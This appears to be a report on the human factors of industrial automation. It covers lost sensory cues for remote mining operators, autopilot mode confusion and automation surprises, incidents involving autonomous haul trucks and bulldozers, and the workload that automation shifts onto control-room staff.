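A driller standing beside the machine can hear the drill enter a cavity or a band of clay. At one underground mine that Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited, the person supervising the drills sat in an underground control room and could not hear these sounds. A person still had to take over from the automated drills in difficult ground, where the sound would probably have been most useful. The researchers also heard a suggestion that the drills' designers should spend more time on site.

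A rock fall at the same mine buried and destroyed a drill while it was working autonomously. The rocks would probably have killed a driller standing next to it. This is a strong reason not to send drillers back to the rock face to listen. A better remedy would be to bring the sound to the control room or have the drill measure the ground. By 2023, the manufacturer Sandvik had demonstrated a concept drill with rock sensing but was not yet selling it.

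Longwall miners described a similar loss. At an Australian coal mine, automation had moved two members of each crew to a control room on the surface, while the rest stayed underground in less hazardous places. The control-room operators had plenty of information on their screens, but they could not hear the equipment, feel it vibrate, or see anywhere the cameras did not point. They also sometimes had trouble communicating with the miners underground.

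This mine limited the loss in an unusual way, by rotating its miners between shifts in the control room and shifts underground. Haight and Burgess-Limerick thought this helped the miners keep their knowledge of conditions underground. An operator who has recently stood next to the equipment can probably fill in some of what the screen doesn't show. But the two researchers expected further automation to leave fewer underground jobs to rotate through.

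Experience also seems to have helped at an underground metal mine where a control room ran an automated train with 21 wagons. Staff there used "do a number 22" to mean trying to fill one wagon too many. A person standing at the loading point could see that the last wagon had gone past. The researchers report that inexperienced control-room operators were more likely to make such errors, and that it is hard to learn about the underground equipment from the surface. As Bainbridge feared, problems may arise when the experienced operators retire.

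### Rough roads and the loader's bucket

People who supervise several underground loaders from a control room don't feel the bumps that a driver would, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard that they may let the machines travel at speeds that increase the need for maintenance. As reported, this is mainly a problem of cost. The researchers did not link it to any injury, and mines keep people out of the areas where autonomous loaders run.

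A water-cart operator at a surface mine said that the roads had become rougher when the driverless trucks arrived. The operator blamed "tram tracks", presumably ruts that form because the trucks keep to the same line, and suggested offsetting their paths, especially at intersections. Drivers of manual trucks would also have felt the ruts and might have steered around them. After automation, only people in the remaining manual vehicles could notice them.

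Sensors may be able to replace this cue more easily than the sight of a wet road. Mining Weekly's *Autonomous haul road hazard detection for mines* describes a product from Kal Tire and Decoda that uses cameras and laser scanners mounted on haul trucks. It alerts staff to hazards such as spilled rock, undulations and jolts strong enough to damage a truck. The article's examples don't include wet surfaces, and it relies on the makers' description rather than on a trial.

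The loader operator who watched for camera shake had found a replacement cue without a designer's help. The cue was useful because pressing the bucket too hard against the ground lifts the loader's front wheels and makes its wheels spin. Wheel spin damages the wheels and is hard to notice from a control room, although the mine later added an on-screen warning. Camera shake would normally count as a defect, so an engineer who stabilised the image could easily remove the operator's best sign that the bucket had touched the ground.

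### Trials of sight, sound and motion

In theory, a remote operator should perform worse than one aboard the machine. *Teleoperation of Mobile Equipment* (1995) compares a machine with someone aboard to an exoskeleton, an extension of the operator's own body. The operator acts, senses the result at once and corrects the action. On this view, moving the operator away weakens the connection between action and sensation. Some lost sensations may matter more than others, and bulldozers provide the most direct test.

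Bulldozers can fall into hidden voids in coal stockpiles. *Remote Vision System for Dozers on Coal Stockpiles*, by NIOSH researchers Schiffbauer, Yenchek and Lutz, reports 18 deaths at US coal stockpiles since 1980, mostly of bulldozer operators. Earlier attempts at remote control had failed partly because operators lost the "feel" of the machine and worked much less efficiently.

After watching bulldozers at work, the researchers decided that a remote operator would need a continuous all-round view, stereo sound and a sense of how far the machine was tilting. They began with the view, giving operators goggles that changed the picture as the wearer's head turned. Operators found the goggles uncomfortable, too heavy for an eight-hour shift and too narrow in their field of view. They found a large monitor more acceptable, but could not see the edges of the blade properly until the researchers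 added more cameras.

The picture then arrived half a second to a second late, enough time for the bulldozer to travel about 1.8 to 3.6 metres at its top speed of 8 miles per hour. The researchers therefore switched to an analogue system with no noticeable delay and four screens arranged in a circle. They tested it with a driver aboard the bulldozer, so they did not learn how well anyone could operate the machine through the screens. They also did not test sound or build a device to reproduce the machine's tilt, so their conclusion that remote operators would need motion cues remained an assumption.

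In a 2014 thesis at the University of Queensland, J. J. Dudley compared combinations of visual, auditory and motion cues for remote bulldozer operators doing a standard pushing task. According to a summary by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, picture quality affected performance most, and motion cues added no further benefit. The remote operators still took longer than drivers aboard the machine, so they were missing something that the added motion did not supply.

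Research on remotely driven road vehicles also suggests that image quality matters. These vehicles send compressed video over mobile networks, and the compression changes with signal strength. *Quantifying the Influence of Image Quality on Operator Reaction Times* reports a user study in which image quality had a significant effect on operators' performance.

More information does not always help operators. The loaders at Northparkes, an Australian mine, have microphones that let control-room operators listen to the machine, but the operators leave the sound off because they find it more of a nuisance than a help. In a doctoral thesis on remote vehicle operation, Mutzenich (2022) found that people understood what was happening around the vehicle less well when they also had a rear-view video feed. An extra cue takes up attention, and an operator supervising several machines may have little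 to spare.

### Which lost cues matter

The evidence is strongest for sight, because experiments have shown that operators perform worse with a poor picture. The case for wet roads is also fairly strong. Incident records confirm that driverless trucks slide on roads whose condition the software cannot detect in advance, and how this happens is well understood. But the evidence lacks a fair comparison with human drivers on the same roads.

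The only evidence on whether sound helps comes from operators' reports, and they conflict. The drillers and longwall miners missed hearing their machines, whereas the loader operators had the sound and turned it off. Both groups may be right about their own work, since a change in a drill's sound can indicate what the rock is like, while much of a loader's noise may be of no use to the operator. A mine could test whether drill sound helps by sending it to the control room on only some shifts and comparing how quickly operators noticed a cavity or clay.

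The bulldozer trial is good evidence that operators don't need motion cues for routine pushing, but it measured performance on a standard task and didn't test whether operators noticed when something went wrong. An accident at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in May 2019 suggests that the difference matters. A trainee supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers was looking into a fault on one of them when another reversed into an excavator. According to the regulator's investigation, quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, the bulldozer pushed the excavator about 1.5 metres sideways, then struck it several more times as it continued toward its programmed position. It stopped about 14 seconds after the first impact, when it had lost traction and its control system registered a fault. The excavator's operator was unhurt. The trainee's screen included small camera views of the bulldozer,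 but a driver in its cab would have felt the first blow. An alarm triggered by a sudden jolt might have alerted the trainee just as well, without reproducing the machine's ordinary movement.

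## Machines whose next move people cannot predict

The trainee at Wilpinjong had only small camera views of the bulldozer that hit the excavator. Other operators have a good view of their machine and are still wrong about what it will do next, often because it has many modes and can switch between them without instruction from the operator.

A typical airliner has about 25 modes for controlling thrust, direction and height, according to Boeing researchers quoted in the magazine AeroSafety World (2008). The researchers found that some pilots misunderstood these modes. For example, some wrongly assumed that the vertical navigation modes, which manage climbs and descents, always take their target altitudes from the flight plan.

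A pilot who is wrong about the current mode may make a mode error, which is an action that would be right in a different mode. This often leads to an automation surprise, in which the machine does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. The computer scientist John Rushby (2002) explains in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* that such surprises occur when a machine departs from its operator's mental model, the picture of the machine that the operator uses to predict its behaviour.

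Pilots can hardly avoid using a simplified picture of how an autopilot works. The diagrams that define its logic run to dozens of pages, and Hutchins and colleagues doubted that even the engineers who wrote that logic could easily understand all of it. A simplified picture works well until the pilot meets a situation where a missing detail matters.

### An altitude capture, step by step

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. In these aircraft, the pilot gives the autopilot two kinds of instruction for a climb. One sets how the aircraft climbs, for instance at a fixed rate or a fixed airspeed. The other, altitude capture, makes the aircraft level off at the altitude the pilot has selected. If capture is not armed, the aircraft keeps climbing.

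One crew's climb went as follows:

1. A controller cleared the crew to climb from 2,100 feet to 5,000 feet. The captain selected 5,000, which armed the capture, and set a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute.
2. Passing 4,000 feet, the captain pressed a button to climb at a fixed airspeed instead. The capture stayed armed.
3. Three seconds later, the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet for the autopilot to start levelling off. It switched to a special mode for doing this, and the switch disarmed the capture. On the mode display, the word for the armed capture disappeared and the name of the new mode came up.
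4. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to set a faster climb, of about 4,000 feet per minute. This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode. With the capture disarmed, nothing now limited the climb.
5. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain remarked, and pressed the button that holds the current altitude. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded repeatedly.

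If the captain had turned the wheel a moment earlier, the aircraft would have climbed faster and then levelled off. Nobody can read a display in a tenth of a second, so the usual advice to check the mode before acting would not have helped. The captain then had perhaps 15 seconds to notice the missing word, but a blank space does not attract much attention.

The captain also got the cause wrong, because the capture had armed and then disarmed. An engineer who took the captain's remark literally would have looked for a fault in the arming mechanism and found none.

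Rushby wanted to show that a computer could find this trap before a pilot fell into it. He wrote one short description of the autopilot's mode changes and another of what a pilot might reasonably believe about them. In the pilot's version, the capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot turns it off. A program then worked through every possible sequence of events, looking for a point where the two descriptions disagreed about whether the aircraft would level off. It found that three events are enough to produce a disagreement: the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects a climb mode.

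The program has an advantage over test pilots in a simulator, who can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. But it can compare the autopilot only with beliefs that someone has written down, and Rushby made up a plausible set himself. He also said he did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot. Interviews with pilots could supply the beliefs, so that hazard analysis could directly use what pilots know, including their mistakes.

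### A condition missing from the manual and the display

The MD-88's display at least showed that the capture was no longer armed, but Degani and Heymann's *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* describes a modern airliner whose pilots had no practical way to work out what the autopilot would do.

Suppose this aircraft is climbing from 5,000 to 9,000 feet and starts to level off at 7,000. At 8,500 feet, a controller tells the crew to go back down. If the pilot selects 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends to that altitude and levels off, but if the pilot selects 6,000 feet, it keeps climbing indefinitely. The result depends on whether the new altitude is above or below the one at which the aircraft began levelling off.

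That starting altitude varies with how fast the aircraft is climbing and other factors. The display did not keep the figure, so a pilot would have to catch the moment when the mode changed and read the altitude then. Degani and Heymann report that the manual and the training also left out the rule. A similar omission later occurred with the Boeing 737 MAX. They call the rule practically unknown among pilots, though they did not survey pilots to check.

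They also quote a report that a crew sent to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The aircraft was climbing to 27,000 feet and had reached 26,500 when a controller told the crew to descend to 24,000. The first officer selected 24,000, but the aircraft had already begun levelling off, and it continued to climb at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which by then was 28,500 feet.

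Degani and Heymann seem only partly right here to insist that the problem in such cases is not inattention. The autopilot's rule made the mistake possible, but at 300 feet per minute a climb of 2,000 feet takes nearly seven minutes, and the altitude was on display throughout. The slow climb and the lack of any warning made the mistake easy to miss.

According to Degani and Heymann, some pilots respond to these surprises by blaming themselves for not paying attention, while others record a malfunction and ask a mechanic to repair the autopilot, which always passes its checks. Either way, the manufacturer is unlikely to learn that the display lacks something pilots need. Teaching pilots the rule would not be enough, because they would still need to know the altitude at which levelling off began. Degani and Heymann conclude that the display has to change, unless the manufacturer redesigns the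 autopilot's behaviour.

### How many pilots were surprised

The best-known figures come from *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989), a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. In a glass cockpit, computer-driven screens replace most of the dials. Wiener gave volunteers a questionnaire in 1986 and again in 1987. Among pilots with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% that there were still modes and features they did not understand.

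Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, put the same two statements to Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline. They sent 887 questionnaires and received 135 replies (15%). Of those who replied, 67% said the automation still surprised them and 45% said it had modes or features they did not understand.

The 45% is more than twice Wiener's 20%, although Sarter and Woods describe their results as basically the same as his. Experience may explain part of the difference. At most a third of the pilots with 1,200 hours or more on the 737-300 said there were modes they did not understand, compared with about half of those with fewer hours. Previous experience with another glass cockpit also seemed to help. Among pilots without it, 72% reported surprises, compared with 42% of those with it, although only 19 pilots had it.

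A pilot who is surprised once a year can agree with the first statement as truthfully as one who is surprised every week. Sarter and Woods therefore also asked pilots to describe particular surprises. The answers are more useful to a designer than the percentages:

- **Rejected entries (54 reports).** Three slightly different versions of the flight computer's software were in use at once, and they required some data in different formats. The computer answered a wrong format with "Invalid Entry" and no hint of the right one. Pilots often met this problem when they were short of time, and in some cases it contributed to an aircraft leaving its assigned altitude.
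- **The calculated flight path (38 reports).** Pilots could not picture the climb or descent that the computer had worked out, so they could not tell what it would do next. Nine of these reports concerned aircraft that did not start down at the planned point.
- **Mode changes the pilot had not commanded (28 reports).** Most often, a pilot had set a rate of climb or descent that took the airspeed out of its permitted range. The autopilot then switched modes to protect the airspeed, which could change the rate sharply.

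In one case, an aircraft surprised its crew by not starting its planned descent. A controller had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and they had not entered the change in the flight computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. Once the crew worked out what was wrong and started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to return to its planned path. This set off an air traffic control alert and took the aircraft to its maximum permitted speed.

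Pilots with a bad experience may have been more likely to reply, so the 135 who did may not be typical. But Sarter also watched ten crews during 15 simulator sessions as they learned to fly the 737-300, and saw the same kinds of difficulty late in the training. The crews quickly learned the steps for ordinary tasks but did not understand how the parts of the system affected one another. A pilot might correctly describe how the automatic throttles behave in a normal takeoff but struggle to work out what they would do in an aborted one.

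### Why pilots can like automation that surprises them

Most pilots in these studies also liked the automation. Wiener found that pilots were generally enthusiastic about flying the 757 but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload and errors.

Flight Safety Foundation's *Transition to Glass* (1999) contains two later studies of pilots' experience. In the first, Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation surveyed pilots of highly automated aircraft in the Asia-Pacific region, whereas the other researchers had studied US airlines. It received 1,268 replies. The second was designed to show how a pilot's opinion changes with experience, which a single survey cannot do.

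Wiener, Rebecca Chute and John Moses followed Continental Airlines pilots who were moving to the 757, most of whom had never flown a glass cockpit before. The pilots filled in questionnaires on the first day of training, three to four months later, and again after about a year of flying the aircraft. The study began with 147 usable sets of answers and ended with 99. The researchers also interviewed 20 of the airline's pilots, as well as instructors and managers.

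Most of the pilots had high morale, little apprehension and a positive view of the training and the automation. Their shared worries included possibly losing basic flying skill and having too little time to look out of the window. All of them had volunteered, and a third dropped out, so the final group may have been happier than the airline's pilots as a whole.

The researchers attributed these attitudes partly to the machines and partly to the company that introduced them. They thought automation had by then proved itself to sceptical pilots, but they also pointed to the popular managers of the 757 programme and the optimism of an airline that was recovering from bankruptcies and strikes.

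Pilots can sincerely like a machine that surprises them because they judge it over hundreds of hours, and the surprises take up only a few moments. Hutchins and colleagues surveyed pilots who flew the 757 or 767 for about 530 hours a year. A pilot with that schedule and one surprise a month would fly about 44 hours between surprises, and could reasonably call the automation both excellent and puzzling.

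The timing of the surprises matters too. Wiener's *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* reported that the equipment worked "as advertised" and was highly reliable. It reduced physical work but demanded more planning and monitoring. Wiener called automation "clumsy" if it helps most when pilots have little to do and adds work when they are already busy. Sarter and Woods found this pattern in the 737-300. Pilots had the most trouble moving between levels of automation, which they usually had to do during a busy climb or descent. An overall rating of the automation gives a designer little information about these busy periods.

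All these surveys date from the 1980s and 1990s, and cockpits have changed since, so their percentages are a poor guide to how pilots of the newest aircraft would answer. Surprises probably still arise in the same way, because the cause is not specific to one cockpit. They occur when a machine changes its behaviour under a rule that the operator does not know or has no reason to think of at that moment.

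### Trucks and roads that exist only in software

Wiener (1990) thought the cockpit findings probably applied to other industries, such as nuclear power, medicine and manufacturing. They seem to apply to mining as well. In June 2014, for example, a worker calibrating a driverless truck in Western Australia accidentally switched it to manual mode. Fifteen seconds later, the truck ran up the bank of earth beside the road.

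Even simple machines can cause such errors. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched US records of 91,957 mining injuries and near misses from 2010 to 2020 and found 76 that mentioned automation, none of which involved automated mining machines. Most of the 76 involved equipment such as conveyors, doors and palletisers that someone had switched between manual and automatic by accident or because they did not know which mode it was in. Some of the workers broke an arm or a leg.

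Driverless trucks at mines add a difficulty that pilots do not face, because the person a truck surprises is often driving a different vehicle and has another job to do. A pilot, by contrast, has trained on the autopilot and sits in front of its mode display.

Companies reported 53 incidents with driverless haul trucks to the Western Australian regulator between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of them, the most common type, a vehicle with a driver entered a truck's path and the truck braked. Seven of these 18 ended in a collision.

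The best-documented collision happened on a night shift in August 2014 at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes what went wrong. A control-room operator directed an autonomous truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection and the loop existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen for following the truck's path but was not fully aware of where the truck was going. When the driver realised it was turning, they tried to get out of the way. The truck detected the cart but, at about 40 km/h, could not stop in time. The driver had minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

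The truck was following a road layout that the driver could not see through the windscreen. A driver who sees no intersection ahead has little reason to check a screen for a truck that might turn at one. The regulator faulted how the company planned and assigned roads in the control system. Requiring every road to be marked on the ground before it went live in the software would have removed much of the surprise.

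Using an in-cab screen also means looking away from the road. In January 2015, the driver of a light vehicle could not see an approaching truck's path on the screen and zoomed out to find it. The driver then saw the truck's headlights turning towards the vehicle, and the two stopped 5 to 10 metres apart. One night in June 2019, a water-cart driver misread a truck's position on the map and stopped 3 metres from the truck. In another near miss, the driver was concentrating on a screen between the front seats and could not see the road.

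The drivers of bulldozers that clean up around an excavator have a similar problem. The software can switch a truck's lane to the other side of the excavator, and the new lane may run into the area where a bulldozer is working. Pascoe and colleagues, whom Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote, found that this surprised bulldozer drivers who were not watching their screens. At the mine, which was also Jimblebar, clean-up machines had more incidents than any other equipment of their kind. A bulldozer driver has to watch the blade and the ground, so a warning that depends on watching a screen is likely to be missed when it is needed. A sound in the cab when a lane is about to move might work better, provided it does not go off so often that drivers learn to ignore it.

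People can also become too sure of what a truck will do. In January 2018, a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than 10 metres in front of a truck that had braked to avoid it. The driver neither stopped nor reported the incident. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think the driver more likely trusted the truck to stop than failed to see it. That trust would be justified on most days, but on a wet road the truck might have slid into the vehicle.

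### The restarted truck of 2018

Being inside one of the trucks did not help a worker predict a collision at a mine in October 2018. The mine had set up a single lane so that other trucks could get past a stopped one. The worker restarted the stopped truck and drove into that lane while a second truck was passing from behind, out of the worker's view, and the two collided.

A restarted truck takes some time to begin broadcasting its position, but the worker presumably assumed that the system could detect the truck as soon as it was ready to drive. By the time the second truck could respond, it was too close to stop.

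According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, every component worked as intended. The delay before the truck began broadcasting was harmless while the truck stood still. The hazard was that a person could drive off before the delay ended. A light showing that the truck was broadcasting would have given the worker the missing information. Preventing the truck from moving until it was broadcasting would have been safer.

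### Two trucks that moved as workers boarded them

In December 2019, two workers at another Western Australian mine were about to board two stopped autonomous trucks when both trucks drove forward. The mining regulator, DMIRS, described the incident in *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021).

A trailer that provided part of the mine's wireless coverage failed, and some vehicles lost contact with the network. The system drew a safety bubble around them, a zone that autonomous trucks must not enter. The two trucks nearby were still connected, but they had stopped to wait for the zone to clear. It seemed obvious that they had lost contact too, because an autonomous truck also stops when it loses contact, and workers then have to recover it by hand.

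The waiting trucks were in what the system calls exception mode. A truck in this mode stands still but keeps its last command and resumes it as soon as nothing is in its way, so it is not safe to approach. Workers should board a truck only when it is in a different state, "suspended". From a distance, the two states look the same except for the mode indicator lights.

The workers' beliefs and the real state of affairs differed on three points:

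| | What people at the mine believed | What was the case |
|---|---|---|
| Why the two trucks had stopped | They had lost contact with the network | Vehicles near them had lost contact |
| Whether the trucks could restart on their own | They could not | They could, once the safety bubble had gone |
| What would happen if someone deactivated the nearby vehicles | Nothing, since the trucks could not move | The safety bubble would disappear and release the trucks |

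Acting on these beliefs, staff deactivated the nearby vehicles one by one while the two workers walked up to the trucks. When they deactivated the last vehicle, the safety bubble disappeared. The trucks sounded their horns twice, the signal for forward movement, and set off. One worker got into the cab, braked and switched the truck to manual. The other stepped out of the way as the second truck drove past.

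This was a mode error that several people made together. Deactivating the vehicles would have been harmless if the trucks had been suspended, just as turning the wheel in the MD-88 would have been harmless a moment earlier. In both cases, an ordinary action removed the only thing restraining the machine. At the mine, the people in danger were not necessarily the ones who took that action, so even a worker who fully understood exception mode might not have known that someone was about to release the truck.

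The first official summary of the event repeated the mistaken belief that the two trucks had lost communication. The regulator corrected this in a fuller report about 17 months after the event.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick give this as another example of an accident in which all systems worked as designed. The communications trailer did fail, but the trucks then correctly stopped for the safety bubble, resumed when it had gone and sounded their horns before moving. A designer who asked only what would happen if the network failed would have been reassured that the trucks stop, but the danger lay in what people would conclude from seeing them stopped.

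Companies have an interest in saying that nothing failed, so such statements need checking. In February 2019, an autonomous truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine stopped when it lost its wireless connection, then reversed into a parked truck after the connection returned. Fortescue's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick thought there had clearly been some kind of communications error. Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that no equipment defect was involved in an incident between an autonomous truck and an excavator at the state's Goonyella coal mine. His statement carries more weight than a similar one from a company would.

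DMIRS found that the two workers had not looked at the trucks' indicator lights, and suggested that earlier network trouble might have made people less alert to the danger. It also noted that staff could override functions designed as critical safety controls, and that the trucks could not detect a person about to board. It told companies to improve training and make sure field workers could recognise when a truck was safe to approach, and asked them to consider moving stopped trucks by remote control. Better training would help with exception mode, but workers would still have to remember it during a network failure, with several vehicles out of action. With remote control, nobody would have to walk up to the truck.

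## The work that automation leaves to people

The two workers who walked up to the waiting trucks in December 2019 were there to recover them, a job that exists only because the trucks have no drivers. Researchers call such tasks residual work, meaning work that remains or arises for people after a company automates a machine.

The work left to people includes tasks that the old operators did but nobody wrote down. If nobody notices these tasks, they may stop getting done. Other tasks are new and tend to collect in the control room, where one person can end up with more than they can handle.

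### What metro drivers did besides driving

Around 2010, Helsinki planned to run its metro without drivers from 2014, with staff monitoring the trains from a control room. In *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011), Karvonen and colleagues examined what the metro would lose by removing its drivers. In three linked studies, they used core-task analysis, a method for identifying the demands people must meet for the whole system to reach its goals.

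An earlier paper by the same team, *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work* (2010), probably describes the same three studies. The researchers interviewed 12 people, observed four at work, and held a "mirror data" workshop, in which people discuss material collected from their own work.

The obvious parts of the job were accelerating, braking, and opening and closing the doors. The drivers also watched what was happening around the train, anticipated and reacted to events, and passed information between groups of people in the metro system. The researchers concluded that removing the drivers could reduce service quality and cause safety problems unless someone or something took over these roles.

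The metro organisation chose the participants, and the researchers observed only four people. The studies are good evidence that drivers did this extra work, but they do not show how often it prevented harm. Helsinki later dropped its plan for driverless trains, so nobody could compare the metro before and after automation.

The trade publication Railway Technology reports that a train driver in London, making a last visual check before leaving a station, saw "a tiny hand reaching up from the track", although the automatic devices showed that the platform was clear. Mick Whelan, the head of the train drivers' union Aslef, said that only a driver could have averted a possible tragedy. Nigel Holness of London Underground replied that a driverless network would be designed completely differently, so it could not be compared with the existing one.

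Holness was right that the incident does not prove driverless trains are more dangerous. A line built for them might have doors along the platform edge to keep children off the track. But designers can learn from the incident about a job that, without a driver, some other part of the system would have to do.

### New tasks around driverless trucks

Researchers in mining have been able to ask workers what happened after the drivers left. Pascoe (2023), in *From truck driver to systems engineer*, interviewed 25 employees face to face at a Western Australian mine with driverless trucks. They reported that truck driving had fallen drastically and that the mine had introduced new roles and redefined old ones. Three of the remaining tasks were:

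- building the virtual model of the mine that the trucks use
- clearing objects that the trucks have detected
- calling trucks into the loading area.

The driver of a manual truck sees where the road goes, recognises a tumbleweed and judges when there is room to pull in beside the excavator, and hardly thinks of these as tasks. When the truck no longer has a driver, each becomes a separate job for someone else.

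The workers also had to improvise in what Pascoe calls "non-designed situations", where the system did not fit the circumstances. At the Northparkes mine, for example, dust collected on the cameras and laser scanners of the semi-autonomous loaders and caused the automation to fail. According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, the designers were still exploring onboard ways to clean the sensors when the production crews worked out how to dump water on them.

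Mistakes in this work can put people in danger. In May 2018, someone at a Western Australian mine made an error when updating the boundary within which an autonomous drill could move. The drill crossed a line of cones that a human driver would probably have noticed and entered an area where a manned drill was working. Workers nearby saw it coming and called the control room, and it stopped about 15 metres from the manned drill.

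Something similar happened with the driverless trucks at Jimblebar. People in light vehicles had to lock an area in the software before working there. The software kept trucks out of locked areas, but locking was a small task that was easy to forget. Pascoe and colleagues found that trucks drove into work areas when someone forgot to lock the area or did not press the button properly.

Some of the new work has no equivalent at a manual mine. Staff have to test each software update before installing it, because updates can introduce errors. People in the industry told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that the testing takes considerable effort, partly because manufacturers give them little information about what has changed. Automation can also add to existing jobs, as when a more efficient fleet keeps trucks coming and the excavator operator has to load constantly.

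### One person and 25 trucks

Much of the remaining work goes to the control-room operator. "It doesn't stop; it's relentless," one operator told Pascoe in an interview for an earlier study. The operator recalled that a manned mine had 40 truck drivers who could think for themselves. Now one control-room operator looked after an average of about 25 trucks and planned their work, with help from one "builder", who maintains the virtual mine.

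The average workload matters less than what happens when several trucks need help at once. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each truck normally needs one minute of attention an hour. Twenty-five trucks would take up only 25 minutes of an operator's hour. But the trucks share the same roads and wireless network, so a rainstorm or a lost connection can affect many of them together. If ten trucks stop and each takes three minutes to fix, the last one waits 27 minutes for the operator, whereas ten drivers could have dealt with all ten trucks at the same time.

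Pascoe and colleagues described control-room staff who faced network failures, sliding trucks and broken-down machines while trying to monitor the rest of the fleet. Operators found this unpredictability stressful.

The number of machines one person can manage depends on how much each one does by itself. The crews at Northparkes found that one person could control four loaders, but this was too tiring, and they judged three to be the best number. Looking after 25 trucks is less than eight times the work of looking after three loaders, because an operator has to fill the loaders' buckets.

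Interruptions add to the load. Building the virtual mine takes sustained concentration, but people keep asking for permission to enter the site, and workers in the pit can't tell whether the control-room operator is on the telephone or dealing with someone else. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe an operator who was still working through a complicated set of screens for one radio caller when another called. "Don't they listen to each other," the operator said, and then had to ask the second caller to repeat the request.

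A radio call may be a routine request for access or an urgent warning about a slippery ramp, and the operator has to listen to it to find out which.

### Inside seven control rooms

*Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms* (Chirgwin, 2021) reports the most detailed study of this job. Chirgwin observed seven control rooms over six years at four companies mining coal or iron ore in Australia. Some of the control rooms directed manned trucks and others autonomous ones. Chirgwin also interviewed more than 100 people in the industry and worked for five months as a control-room operator at a site where Chirgwin had helped introduce autonomous trucks six years earlier.

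Chirgwin began to understand the work in the control rooms properly only after doing it. The rooms had seemed orderly at first. Operators often worked up to six hours without a break, even to use the toilet, and sometimes a whole 12-hour shift. Several fell asleep at their desks, although the company provided sleep pods. Often nobody was available to relieve an operator, and when a colleague did take over, the operator usually came back early.

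Chirgwin also combined task lists from all seven control rooms and counted 232 tasks involved in running a fleet, not including the work of equipment operators in the pit. The control-room operator had some part in 122 tasks and was responsible for carrying out 52, while no other role was responsible for more than 17.

The number of tasks suggests that companies were using the control room as a convenient place to put extra work, although it does not measure how long the tasks took. For example, all the control-room operators Chirgwin interviewed had to write shift reports, even though the software could record large amounts of data. Operators largely saw these reports as a way to save someone else time. They were also frustrated that engineers rarely consulted them about new technology they would later have to run.

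Operators of manned fleets already considered their workload high. Several who had worked with both manned and autonomous trucks had expected automation to make the job easier, but found that it increased their workload and the amount of communication, even though the autonomous control rooms had more staff, including the new builders. Operators at some mines had to direct both kinds of truck together, which made the job harder still.

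Of 50 control-room operators interviewed, 38 reported health problems, including migraines, poor sleep, weight gain and urinary tract infections. Chirgwin concedes that the study cannot show that the work caused these problems. It did not compare the operators with other shift workers, such as truck drivers. Some links are plausible, though. People who cannot leave their desks, for example, have to put off going to the toilet.

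Chirgwin worked in the control rooms in the study, which probably made it easier to see what a visitor would miss but also gave Chirgwin a personal stake in how companies treat operators. The account of missed breaks is more convincing than the explanations for them, because Chirgwin saw the missed breaks directly.

An experienced trainer independently told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that "burn-out is a big thing" among control-room operators. Much of the rest of their account of workload comes from Chirgwin and Pascoe, so it adds little separate evidence. They describe a vicious circle in which a shortage of operators raises workloads, high workloads cause burn-out, and burn-out worsens the shortage. Exhausted operators seem likely to miss warnings, but this is an inference from the working conditions, not a finding from accident records.

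### A bulldozer hidden by two others

The 2019 collision at the Wilpinjong coal mine is clearer evidence that supervising several machines can be dangerous. The mine's semi-autonomous bulldozers pushed earth along parallel strips called slots. For each slot, the operator chose a bulldozer and made the first push by remote control. The bulldozer then repeated the push by itself for up to 12 passes before the operator had to reconnect to it.

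An excavator with a driver aboard cleaned up behind the slots, in the area the bulldozers reversed into. Manually operated machines were not supposed to work in an active slot, but no collision-avoidance system was operating to enforce this rule.

The trainee supervising three of these bulldozers had a screen with four camera views of the selected one and only two small views of each of the others. The trainee was watching one bulldozer when another stopped pushing, and switched to it to look for the fault. The third had been working by itself for some time and showed no sign of needing attention.

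Meanwhile, the excavator was moving behind a bank of earth that separated it from the slots. It passed the end of the bank and entered the third bulldozer's slot just as that bulldozer was reversing for its next push.

The trainee sensibly attended to the machine with a fault while another machine, which was working normally, was about to hit someone. Haight and Burgess-Limerick consider it understandable that the trainee did not foresee the collision, because the way the screen presented information made it hard to follow all the bulldozers. A more experienced operator might have checked the small pictures more often, but would still have had to look away from them to find the fault. An alarm that sounded whenever a vehicle entered an active slot would have been a better safeguard.

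Operators at a Swedish underground mine expected a similar problem with a proposed workstation that would control machines from several manufacturers. For *Understanding Challenges of Integrating Automation Solutions for Underground Mining* (2022), Man, Åström and Ziobro, who worked for the engineering company ABB, interviewed six remote operators and two managers and held a workshop with seven employees. One participant said, "you are so focused on everything so you will miss small details."

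Some operators also worried about mixing up the controls of different machines. An operator might switch to one manufacturer's loader while still thinking of the controls on another's, which could "somehow mess with your brain". Haul-truck drivers could have similar trouble when they moved between two types of brake pedal, but a remote operator might switch machines many times in a shift.

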